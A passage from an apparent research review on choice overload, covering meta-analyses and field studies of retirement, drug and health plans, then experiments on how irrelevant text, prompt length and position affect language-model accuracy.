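Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman objected to the 2010 meta-analysis in a commentary called *Choice Overload: Is There Anything to It?*, published in the same issue of the journal. They pointed out that many studies have one condition designed to produce overload and another designed to produce the opposite. Averaging the two conditions makes their effects cancel, even if both are real. In the first row of the table above, for example, the simple average of 0.72 and −0.36 is 0.18, which matches neither group's effect.

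Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011) argued in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload* that most of the experiments had simply tested whether larger sets did harm. In 58 of the 63 comparisons, people had no strong prior preferences or expertise, so overload should have had a good chance of appearing. They also recalculated the average without the comparisons that a critic might object to.

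| Comparisons left out | Comparisons remaining | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 0.02 |
| Prior preferences, expertise or time pressure | 56 | 0.04 |
| The same, plus others that critics might dispute | 51 | 0.07 |
| All of the team's own experiments | 47 | 0.03 |
| The team's own, plus prior preferences, expertise or time pressure | 37 | 0.14 |

The team initially left out the conditions with prior preferences. Reviewers asked the team to restore them, and one of those reviewers also co-wrote the commentary that objected to averaging them.

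The reply rebuts the claim that people with clear preferences were masking a strong general effect. Even without the team's own experiments, the average effect is only 0.14, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Also, although clear preferences may protect people from overload, it doesn't follow that people without them will suffer from it.

The reply is less effective against the broader objection. The remaining experiments still differ in how many attributes each option has, how similar the options are and what people are trying to do, so real overload could occur in some of them even if the average effect is near zero.

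The disagreement is partly about what the hypothesis is. Scheibehenne and colleagues interpret it as the claim that more options have adverse consequences, which their average effect contradicts. Chernev and colleagues argue that the lack of a general effect doesn't count against choice overload, because the effect depends on conditions. According to the reply, a hypothesis becomes impossible to test if researchers can always add another condition to it.

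The 2015 meta-analysis partly addresses that worry by naming four conditions, and it reports that the overall effect of set size becomes significant once the analysis takes them into account. This needn't contradict the earlier average. If half of all experiments rushed people and had a d of 0.5, while the other half didn't and had a d of −0.5, the average would be zero even though the effect on rushed people was 0.5. With moderators in the model, the "overall" effect depends on which mix of conditions the analyst treats as typical.

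Chernev and colleagues chose the moderators after the fact, in the sense that they sorted experiments whose results were already known. But several of the original experimenters had deliberately varied time pressure or the number of attributes, so the moderators are not based only on hindsight. A fairer test would be to classify the conditions in advance and then run new experiments, with far more than 21 people in a condition.

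McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, addressed a different weakness of the two earlier analyses. Results from the same paper, study or participants tend to resemble each other, and treating them as independent can make an estimate look more certain than it is. Their model therefore has five levels, with the paper at the top.

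They found that overload varies substantially with the four moderators and with which of six outcomes the experimenters measured. In the 2015 paper, Böckenholt and his co-authors had said that their four measures of overload were equally powerful and could be used interchangeably. The later result makes that hard to accept. Leaving without buying jam, for example, may need a different explanation from regretting a purchase.

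### Studies that nobody published

Any meta-analysis is also vulnerable to publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results. With 80 people, a comparison is statistically significant only if d is at least about 0.45. If significant results are easier to publish, the published effects will be large even if the true effect is small or zero. There are signs of this in the 2010 data, where effects were larger by 0.27 in journal articles than in unpublished work and shrank by about 0.05 with each later year.

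Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014), in *p-Curve and Effect Size*, tried to correct for publication bias by looking only at significant results. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 when there is no effect, but bunch up near zero when there is one. Their distribution therefore gives an estimate of the true effect, however many insignificant results went unpublished.

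They agreed with Chernev and colleagues that opposite effects shouldn't go into one average, so they split the 2010 data in two. Of the 23 results that pointed toward overload, 13 were significant, but only 2 of those had p-values below 0.01, and 6 had p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. More options seemed to help in 31 results. Only 7 of these were significant, but 4 of those had p-values below 0.01.

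The correction cut the estimated overload effect to 0.07, close to zero, while the benefit of larger sets remained. This seriously weakens the view that experiments have already established overload under certain conditions. If those conditions produced overload as reliably as supporters of this view think, the significant results should have included more very low p-values.

Still, 13 results is a small sample, and the margin of error includes sizable effects in either direction. Some kinds of selective analysis also make p-curve estimates too low. Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that the evidence neither confirms nor rules out overload under predictable conditions. They recommended large, direct replications of the original demonstrations before researchers search further for moderators.

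### Newer findings and Schwartz's position

Having too few options may bother people more than having too many. According to *Overchoice and motivation* (2023), a chapter on the teaching site Wikiversity, Reutskaja and others reported in 2022 that feeling deprived of choice predicts dissatisfaction more reliably than feeling there is too much. This finding concerns how people perceive the number of options, not the effect of adding more. Someone who dislikes everything on a list of 30 may well feel that 30 was too few.

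How people react to a long list can also depend on who made it. *Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a series of studies in which people responded well to as many as 60 recommendations from ChatGPT, but less well to long lists from a human adviser. The researchers attribute this to people seeing ChatGPT's recommendations as accurate and tailored to them. The studies measured satisfaction with the recommendations and intention to buy, so they don't show that anybody chose well from the 60. They also date from ChatGPT's first year, when its novelty may have helped.

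The psychologist Barry Schwartz, who popularized the idea of overload in *The Paradox of Choice* (2004), still defends it. In *Cut the number of choices you make each day*, a July 2026 Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, he says that hundreds of studies show "there can be too much of a good thing". The examples include the jam study, the essay topics, and the pension and insurance plans that people are less likely to join when more are offered. Schwartz accepts that overload doesn't affect everyone all the time, and that car enthusiasts happily study a nearly endless list of cars.

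Put that way, the claim is compatible with the meta-analyses, since an average effect of zero doesn't mean that overload never happens. Schwartz also says that overload is especially hard on "maximizers", people who always want the best. Four studies in the 2010 data tested this and none could confirm it, although a better questionnaire for identifying maximizers might change that.

Schwartz also says that people often make worse decisions when they have more options. These meta-analyses can't settle that, because they didn't measure how good the choices were.

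## People's choices in real markets

Most laboratory experiments on overload ask people to choose something like a chocolate or a pen, where a poor choice matters little. Records from employers, insurers and shopping sites cover decisions worth hundreds of dollars a year, and some show how much money people lost. But whoever offered one group more options than another usually had a reason, which may also explain why the groups chose differently.

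### Retirement funds and shopping messages

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary before tax. Employees decide whether to join and which funds to invest in. In *How Much Choice is Too Much?*, Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang (2003) studied the 2001 records of 793,794 employees in 647 plans run by the investment company Vanguard. The plans had between 2 and 59 funds. The study counted anyone who paid in any money as a participant, so it measures deferral, which here means not joining.

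Participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds. The researchers' fitted curve falls from about 75% with 2 funds to about 60% with 59. Most plans had between 10 and 30 funds, though, and over that range the difference is only 3 or 4 points. That difference still matters to the people affected, because those who stay out lose a tax advantage and often an employer contribution. Ten extra funds were associated with about the same drop in participation as an employer contributing 10 cents less for each dollar the employee paid in.

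Nobody assigned the number of funds at random. The researchers adjusted for each employee's salary, age, sex, length of service and neighborhood wealth, and for the plan's size, matching contributions and several other features. But a company whose staff are slow to join might add funds to attract them, so low participation could be the cause of a larger number of funds rather than the result. The researchers also did not adjust for whether a company enrolled its staff automatically. If companies offering few funds did this more often, that alone would make participation in their plans higher.

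The researchers also couldn't count the funds on offer directly, so they counted those that at least one participant used. Plans with few participants will tend to have fewer funds in use, so this error should hide an overload effect rather than create a false one. The study is good evidence that longer fund lists go with lower participation, but weaker evidence that they cause it.

People who do join a retirement plan seem to shorten the list of funds. Huberman and Jiang (2006), in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, found that participants typically used three or four funds, whether their plan offered 4 or 59. A longer list may still change which funds they pick. According to TIAA's *The Effects of Choice Proliferation on Retirement Savings Behavior* (2008), participants with more funds available tend to move away from stocks and toward bonds and money-market funds. Over a career,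 that would usually mean a smaller pension, but it isn't a mistake for someone who can't afford to take risks.

*The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform, that gives much better evidence of cause. When a shopper asked a seller about a product and hadn't bought anything five minutes later, the platform sent a follow-up message. For two months in 2020, the experiment varied the number of products in that message from one to four. About 1.6 million people saw such a message. The product they had asked about always came first, so the extra products didn't push it down the list.

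*As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, in UCLA Anderson Review, reports that messages showing two products worked best. Shoppers were less likely to buy anything from a message showing three or four. The drop was larger for expensive products and during the working week, and smaller for clothing than for electronics, beauty products or food. However, the study included so many shoppers that even a very small effect would be easy to detect.

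As much as 64% of the drop came from people who didn't click on any product. In de Lara and Dean's experiment, by contrast, people mostly started searching and then gave up, which was evidence against the idea that people avoid large sets out of dread. The Alibaba result fits that idea better, and Long and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have expected to regret a wrong choice. But we can't tell from clicks what anyone felt, and a message with four products may look more like an advertisement.

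Four products is not a long list, and these shoppers could still buy anything else on the platform. The experiment therefore shows that recommending more products can reduce purchases, but not that shoppers had too many options. It also can't show whether the people who ignored the message later bought something better.

More options can also both attract people and put them off. Natan found that adding options on a food-delivery platform brought in new customers but made consumers order less often. The large jam display had a similar mixed effect.

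### Forty drug plans

In 2006 Medicare began to cover prescription drugs through plans sold by private insurers, and a typical retiree could choose from more than 40. Each plan charges a fixed premium, and members also pay part of the cost of each drug. In *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Abaluck and Gruber (2011) used the prescriptions filled by 477,393 people to calculate what each person would have paid under every drug plan available locally.

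Only 12.2% of these people had chosen their cheapest plan. That is better than the 2.5% expected from picking at random among 40 plans, but on average they could have cut their spending by 30.9%. Their total spending averaged $953 for the part of the year when they were enrolled, so the saving would have been about $300.

Retirees can't know in January which drugs they will need that year, but their choices looked even worse when the researchers calculated the best plan from the previous year's prescriptions instead of that year's. People weren't simply paying extra for security, since over 70% could have found a cheaper plan that exposed them to no more risk.

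People's main mistake seems to have been giving far more weight to the premium than to what their drugs would cost them. They also judged a plan's features without considering whether they would need them. Standard coverage had a gap, known as the donut hole, in which members paid the full price of their drugs after reaching a certain level of spending. About 10% of people bought a plan that covered the gap, and light users, who would rarely reach it, were as likely to buy one as heavy users.

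Part of the difficulty may therefore be working out the total cost. *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans?*, a review of the behavioral evidence, describes three randomized experiments in which people chose cheaper plans when they saw a single estimate of their yearly cost instead of separate premiums, deductibles and co-payments. It also cites a 2006 survey in which 77% of people found it useful to have more companies to choose from and 71% thought there were too many choices, so at least 48% must have held both views.

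Economists have disputed how many of these choices were mistakes. Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers, in a comment also titled *Choice inconsistencies among the elderly* (2016), found that 79% of decisions from 2006 to 2010 were consistent with the basic rules of consumer theory. They also found that a model without psychological biases predicted new choices better than one with them.

The 79% and the 12.2% are compatible because they measure different things. Someone who pays more for a plan from a familiar company hasn't chosen the cheapest plan, but may still be choosing consistently. The dispute is therefore largely about whether features such as the company's name are worth paying for. The potential savings look solid. *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2013) repeated the analysis on the full set of Medicare drug claims and again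 found large potential savings.

The study didn't compare people who had 40 plans with people who had 5, so it doesn't show that 40 plans were too many. The same people might have overlooked their drug costs with any number of plans. In an early version of the research, Abaluck and Gruber estimated that retirees would probably have been better off with only the three plans that were cheapest on average, but they found that removing plans at random would not have helped.

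### Worse plans on longer lists

Abaluck and Gruber (2022), in *When Less is More*, studied the effect of the number of plans directly, using health insurance for school employees in Oregon. Each of about 240 districts chose which plans to offer from a statewide menu. The state negotiated the premiums, so a district couldn't change them by offering more plans. Until 2011 a district could offer at most four plans, and in 2012 the state removed the limit.

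The researchers compared each district with itself as its number of plans changed, and adjusted for how much medical care each employee used. The table covers the largest insurer, whose plans gave members access to nearly the same doctors. All amounts are yearly differences compared with having two plans. The third column is the second minus the fourth.

| Plans offered | Cost of the chosen plan | Cost of the cheapest plan | Savings missed |
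|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +$105 | −$159 | +$264 |
| 4 | +$128 | −$280 | +$408 |
| 5 | +$302 | −$135 | +$437 |
| 6 | +$224 | −$343 | +$567 |
| 7 | +$450 | −$292 | +$742 |

The best plan available to an employee cost $292 less with seven plans than with two, yet the employee paid $450 more. The value of the choice therefore fell, at least in money, and not just the hit rate. The researchers got similar results when they allowed for people's willingness to pay more to avoid risk.

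The comparison is better evidence of causation than the retirement study, because it follows the same districts over time and prices didn't depend on the number of plans. Districts still chose when to add plans and which ones to add, so something else could have changed at the same time. Removing the limit raised the average number of plans from 3.5 to 5.4, which by these estimates cost each employee about $157 a year.

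Abaluck and Gruber tested choice overload as an explanation for this and rejected it. For each number of plans offered, they estimated how employees weighed premiums, expected costs and other features. They then applied each of these decision rules to every list in the data. If long lists confuse people, the rule estimated from people with seven plans should lead to worse choices than the rule estimated from people with two. The average costs were nearly the same, at $2,790 under the seven-plan rule and $2,785 under the two-plan rule. The rules for three to six plans gave costs between $2,713 and $2,770, so costs did not rise steadily with the number of plans.

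The longer lists were worse because they contained worse plans. District managers seem to have recognized the good plans and offered those first. A plan that cost $1,000 more on average was 10 percentage points less likely to be on a district's list. For example, suppose a district offers two plans, costing $2,400 and $2,600, and employees split evenly between them, paying $2,500 on average. If the district adds a plan costing $3,400 and one employee in five takes it while the rest still split evenly, the average rises to $2,680, even though employees are no worse at judging plans.

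The theoretical chooser gained from going from 5 options to 100 because the new options were, on average, as good as the old ones. In Oregon the added plans were worse on average, and many employees bought the worse plans. Kamenica's buyers would expect a longer list to be worse and hold back from buying.

Employees made many of their mistakes regardless of how many plans they were offered. Fewer than half chose the cheapest plan, although they often had only two to four to choose from. Most stayed in their existing plan, and those who switched tended to move to a similar plan nearby in the benefits table, regardless of how much they saved.

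One result fits the overload account. Employees choosing between two plans gave about equal weight to a dollar of premium and a dollar of expected medical costs, while those choosing among seven gave the premium about three times as much weight. Other habits, such as staying with the old plan, varied in ways that offset this, so the overall cost hardly changed. The test covers only two to seven plans, and people may use a different rule when they have forty.

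### Experiments with a best answer

Experimenters can avoid the problem of worse options by deciding what goes on the list. In *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices*, Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2012) asked 111 people to choose among lotteries that all paid the same $25 prize but had different chances of winning, from about 34% for the worst to about 80% for the best. A higher chance of the same prize is better regardless of someone's attitude to risk, so nobody could have a good reason to choose any lottery but the best.

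To find the best lottery, people had to add up the chances of the cards that would make each one pay. When they saw all 16 lotteries at once, they picked the best one 23% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. On average they gave up 14 percentage points of winning chance, worth $3.50. Picking at random would have cost them about $5.70. The researchers varied whether people saw the lotteries all at once or in stages, but there were always 16, so these figures measure how much the mistakes cost, not whether people would have done better with fewer options.

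Barnes and colleagues varied how many drug plans medical trainees could choose from when picking one for someone else. The trainees chose the cheapest plan 48% of the time overall, and their odds of doing so were about ten times higher with three plans than with nine. In an earlier study that Barnes and colleagues cite, ordinary adults chose the cheapest plan 46% of the time, and their odds of doing so were four times higher with fewer plans.

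If the 48% is the average of the two tasks, the trainees picked the best plan roughly 74% of the time with three plans and 22% of the time with nine. In the signal-detection formula, 74% with three options corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4. At that d′, they would still have found the best of nine about half the time, but 22% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5.

So the extra plans alone don't explain the drop, if the wrong plans were all about equally bad. The trainees may have compared the plans less carefully when there were more of them. But a list of nine is also more likely to include a plan that costs almost the same as the cheapest one. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to keep the price gap between the two cheapest plans the same in both lists.

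The near-zero laboratory average doesn't rule out losses like these, because it mostly reflects purchases and satisfaction. An Oregon teacher with seven plans could be just as satisfied as one with two while paying $450 more. Of the research on people, the drug-plan experiments are the most similar to the tests of language models, because they measure the hit rate on lists of different lengths. But they stop at nine options, while the tests of models go to 160 and beyond.

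## Experiments on irrelevant text and position in long prompts

The usual explanations for a language model's mistakes on long lists are that wrong entries distracted it, the prompt was too long, or the right entry was in the middle. These explanations come from experiments that add text to a prompt rather than options to a choice. Many of those experiments used models that are now several years old, and some of the effects have since become much smaller.

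### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems, trying many variations of the sentence. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. Jessica is 24 now, and adding how old Claire's father was twenty years ago doesn't change that. Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 95% of the original problems and 72% of the altered ones. It solved only 6 of the 100 problems with every added sentence the researchers tried.

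These figures exaggerate the drop somewhat. The researchers kept only problems that had been solved in their original wording with at least one style of prompt, so any rewording would probably have turned a few lucky successes into failures. But luck can't explain why some added sentences did more harm than others. Codex solved 81% of the problems when the added sentence was off topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63% when it was on topic. Sentences about a character's relatives or neighbors also did more harm than those about strangers.

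When the researchers drew 20 answers to each altered problem, the right answer was among them 99.7% of the time, and taking the most common answer gave 88% accuracy. So the extra sentence mostly made wrong solutions more likely, but the model could usually still find the right one. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72% to 78%.

Adding more distractors lowers accuracy further. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of different shops on a campus, and added between 1 and 15 quantities that the solution didn't need. On problems that took five steps, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy fell from 43% with one irrelevant quantity to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. The scoring was strict, requiring every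 line of the reasoning to be correct, and accuracy on final answers fell less. The extra quantities also made the problems longer, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of distraction from that of length.

Models that reason at length before answering handle irrelevant text better but use more tokens. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to arithmetic problems in Bangla. Ordinary models lost up to 41 points, while reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. Facts about people or things related to the subject of the problem caused the most errors, as they had three years earlier.

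Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested models on more than arithmetic, including tasks in which an agent uses tools. They added a random document, a random chat log or a "hard negative" to each prompt. A hard negative is text that another model wrote to look relevant to the question without helping to answer it. The table gives some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

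| Task | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 88 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 84 | 72 | 72 | 70 |
| Questions that draw on several documents | 84 | 81 | 83 | 33 |
| Serving a shop's customers with tools | 75 | 70 | 40 | 25 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 78 | 71 | 63 | 48 |

On mathematics and science, the hard negatives did about as much harm as random text. They did far more harm on the two tasks where the model has to find what it needs in the prompt, as an agent does when it picks from a list. Some of that harm may not reflect a weakness in the model, because if the invented text contradicted the real documents, even a careful reader could not always have known which to believe. The average is also a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight.

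Random text can also lower scores. The random chat log nearly halved Gemini's score on the shop task, perhaps because chat logs contain requests that an agent can mistake for the customer's. The average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a much smaller model, fell by 64% with a random document and 81% with a hard negative.

### Why related text does more harm

The simplest reason is that related text, unlike random text, supplies a wrong answer. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) measures this directly by giving a model a question with a single irrelevant passage and letting it decline to answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway. Passages with an effect above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points even when the correct passage was next to them, while passages with an effect below 0.2 did much less harm. Different models were largely distracted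 by the same passages, so the problem lies partly in the text. The distracting effect is closely related to confusability, since both concern how easily a wrong item is mistaken for the right one.

A second reason applies to arithmetic, where the distractor can be worded like another quantity in the calculation rather than a candidate answer. Suppose a duck farmer collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The income is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, or $18. Adding that 5 of the eggs are smaller than average doesn't change the answer, but a model that subtracts those 5 gets $8.

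Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced this kind of error inside the 80-layer model Llama 3.3 70B. By layer 22, the names and objects in the story had faded from the model's internal state at the point where it gives its answer. Over the next 14 layers, the model selected which operations to perform. The numbers appeared by layer 40, and later layers did the arithmetic. An irrelevant clause mainly disrupted the choice of operations. To separate the effect of a misleading clause from that of extra words, Qu and Gomes wrote neutral control clauses with the same length and numbers.

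They also found the attention heads responsible. Some made the model more likely to choose the wrong plan, and others made it less likely. Amplifying the second group fixed about half of the failures, which is good evidence that the heads cause the error.

Both explanations fit the theory that close competitors dilute attention most. Lee and colleagues found that models attended disproportionately to distractors, especially when they answered wrongly. That pattern alone doesn't show whether the attention to distractors led to the wrong answers or the reverse, but together with the experiment on attention heads, it gives strong support for distraction by close competitors as a mechanism.

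### Length by itself

Extra text might harm performance even if nothing in it is distracting. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by splitting short problems into the facts and the question and putting filler between them. They also asked the models to recite the facts word for word, to check that the models could still find them. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on those problems fell by 24%.

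Essays used as filler may distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Then, in two small open models, they blocked attention to the filler. They did not do this in closed models, so the table compares Llama with the filler blocked and two larger closed models with spaces. Each cell gives accuracy without filler, then with 30,000 tokens of it.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, blocked filler | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
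|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97% → 47% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| School arithmetic | 86% → 67% | 88% → 81% | 83% → 89% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 63% → 42% | 82% → 81% | 82% → 78% |
| Writing short programs | 57% → 7% | 68% → 65% | 86% → 84% |

Blocked filler receives no attention, so dilution of attention can't explain the Llama column. The filler only put 30,000 positions between the facts and the question. Du and colleagues suspect that such distances are too rare in training. In another experiment, they put the spaces before the facts, so that the facts stayed next to the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points. That distance hadn't changed, so the spaces must have interfered in some other way, perhaps by drawing attention. A small model may also handle thousands of spaces in a row badly just because they are unusual in a prompt.

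The larger models lost much less, and Gemini did better at arithmetic with the filler than without it. Du and colleagues also tested a Claude model, but their published figures for it are identical on two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including the best of mid-2025, and reached a gloomier conclusion. Chroma works on search for AI applications, so it has some commercial interest in short prompts, but it published its code. In its main test, a long text contains one sentence that answers a question, such as what writing advice somebody got from a college classmate. All the models did worse as the surrounding text grew, and they declined faster when the sentence and the question were less alike in meaning. This matters for agents because people seldom describe a task in the words of a tool's description.

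Chroma then added near-misses, such as advice from a college professor or from a high school classmate. One near-miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. A near-miss that doesn't mislead a model in a short prompt may therefore mislead it in a long one.

Models found the sentence more easily when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays into random order than when it left the essays intact. Chroma had no explanation for this. Two experiments with equally long filler can therefore produce different results about the effect of length.

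Chroma also tested models on chat histories of about 113,000 tokens and on extracts of about 300 tokens that held only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the extracts. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they tended to reply that the answer wasn't there. Such replies are the closest thing to deferral in these experiments, and whether they are better than a confident wrong answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of length alone, because a model with the full history also has to search it.

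In a last test, models had to copy out a single word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word hidden among the copies. They also did worse at this as the text got longer. But this task differs from choosing a tool, because the reply grows with the prompt, while an agent that names one tool from a long list writes only a few words.

More recent results suggest that length alone now barely lowers accuracy on easy tasks. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school arithmetic problem at the end of a prompt filled with other problems and their solutions. Nine models solved between 86% and 100% of the problems at prompt lengths of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100% at all three lengths. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, which is about the size of the Llama model that did so badly with spaces, scored 90%, 86% and 94%. These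 problems are too easy to reveal a small decline in a strong model, and each score is based on 50 of them, but a drop of 20 points, like the one found earlier in a small model, should still have shown up.

### The needed document in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) changed the position of the relevant passage in a prompt while keeping the text the same. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave models each question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were the passages that looked most relevant but didn't contain it, so they were the harmful kind of distractor.

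Accuracy was highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and lowest when it was somewhere in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88% of the questions correctly when given only that passage, and 56% when given no passages and relying on what it had learned in training. When that passage was in a bad position among 20 or 30, accuracy fell below 56%, so the model did worse than with no passages.

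Liu and colleagues also tested models on looking up a random string of characters in a list of up to 300 pairs. Several models again did worse when the pair was in the middle of the list, but Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect throughout, so even in 2023 the U-shaped curve did not appear in every model on every task. Extra documents also helped slightly in a more realistic setup, where a search engine supplied the passages and might miss the right one. Going from 20 passages to 50 raised accuracy there, but only by 1 to 1.5 points.

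Later studies found other patterns. *HELMET* (2024) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models did best with text near the end, and often did better with text in the middle than at the beginning. Chroma tried its hidden sentence in 11 positions and found no notable difference. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed rules at five positions in instruction files for coding agents and found no sign of a U-shaped pattern, although the study was not large enough to rule out a small effect of that kind.

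### Where position bias comes from

Language models of this kind read a prompt through many layers, and in each layer every token gathers information from other tokens. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) argues that only causal masking and position encoding make this process depend on where a document appears in the prompt.

Causal masking means that a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. If a prompt has three tokens, and each takes equal shares from itself and every token before it, then after one layer the third token is an equal blend of all three. But half of the second token's content now comes from the first, so in the next layer the third token receives the first token's content directly and also through the second token. After two layers, the third token's content is 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. After three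 layers, the shares are 79%, 18% and 4%. Wu, Wang and colleagues showed in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) that this happens generally, so deeper models favor the start of the prompt more strongly.

Position encoding often has the opposite effect, favoring later text. It represents how far apart two tokens are, and the usual methods tend to weaken attention as that distance grows. The model writes its answer after the prompt, so the last documents are the closest to it. Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which each layer favors nearby text but the layers together favor early text, so a document in the middle gets neither advantage.

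Two newer accounts also trace the preference for recent text to residual connections, through which each layer adds to what a token holds instead of replacing it, so the token keeps much of its own content. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine masking, residual connections and position encoding, and find that together they often produce a U. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the bias for an untrained model with random weights. If that is right, training doesn't create the U, although it can flatten or tilt it.

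The order of documents in training data can teach a model to trust them differently by position. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, point out that search engines put the most relevant-looking documents first. If a model trains on such lists, with the correct document inserted at a random position, the early positions are full of plausible decoys. Suppose the correct document always looks right, while half the wrong documents at the top of the list do and only a tenth of those at the bottom. A correct document is then twice as likely as a wrong one to look right at the top, but ten times as likely at the bottom. The model should therefore learn to trust a promising document less when it comes early, even though this habit would harm it on lists in random order.

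Ma and colleagues tested the idea on Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023. They trained two versions on the same questions, one with the distractors in search order and one with them shuffled. When the right document came first among 20, the search-order version answered 53% of the questions and the shuffled version 62%. The two differed by about 2 points or less when the document came in the middle or at the end. This shows that the order of documents in training examples can create a position bias, at least during further training of an existing model.

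Training on long texts helps too. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed the model Hunyuan-A13B, which at first had trouble with facts between 30% and 80% of the way through a long prompt, but had less trouble as training went on.

Others have tried to correct the bias in a model that is already trained. In *Found in the Middle* (2024), Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues treat the attention a document receives as the sum of a relevance part and a position part. They estimate the position part and remove it, which helps the model use documents in the middle. Attention alone doesn't determine accuracy, though. When Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna's attention heads directly to focus on the right document, the heads did so much more strongly, but accuracy at the worst position fell from 51% to 47%. Their own method, which uses shuffled documents, raised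 it from 51% to 58%.

### What remains in 2026

Ma and colleagues still found a dip in the middle in November 2026, but in Vicuna and the Qwen 2.5 models, which date from 2023 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues offer a better guide to recent models. They put their arithmetic problem either in the middle or at the end of the prompt and varied the text around it. The table shows how many problems the models solved in each position. Each pair of rows shows an earlier and a later model from the same company.

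| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Among unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% → 8% | 98% → 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 100% → 44% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% → 56% | 90% → 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% → 98% | 94% → 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 68% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% → 92% | 94% → 40% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 78% |

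When the target problem was placed among solved problems, three of the four later models did about as well with it in the middle as at the end. All four still lost between 20 and 56 points when the surrounding problems were unanswered, even though that prompt was only an eighth as long. DeepSeek's later model solved fewer problems in the middle than its earlier one, but with 50 problems in each condition, the difference could be chance.

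When Zhang and colleagues surrounded the problem with neutral text from encyclopedia articles and news, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 2 points higher with the problem in the middle of a 64,000-token prompt than at the end. When the surrounding text was solved problems, it had scored 88 points lower in the middle. Most of the earlier models therefore did worse in the middle only when the surrounding text resembled the text needed for the task. Qwen 2.5 7B was the clear exception, losing 30 points even in neutral text. The wrong answers also suggest that similar text caused the difficulty. Among the five earlier models, 76% of the errors in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end, where much of the overlap was coincidence between small whole numbers.

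Part of this may be because a prompt full of unanswered problems leaves some doubt about which one the model is supposed to solve, and the last one is a reasonable guess. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may be measuring interference from other questions rather than difficulty with the middle position itself. Repeating the problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their best, which is consistent with either explanation.

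The effect of length by itself and the original U-shaped effect of position have therefore shrunk the most. A good model of 2026 can solve an easy problem at the end of a 64,000-token prompt, and several can solve it in the middle too, if the surrounding text doesn't compete with it. Related text still distracts models in arithmetic, in questions that draw on several documents and in tasks with tools, especially when the prompt is long or the needed text is in the middle. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the remaining effects may be smaller in those models.

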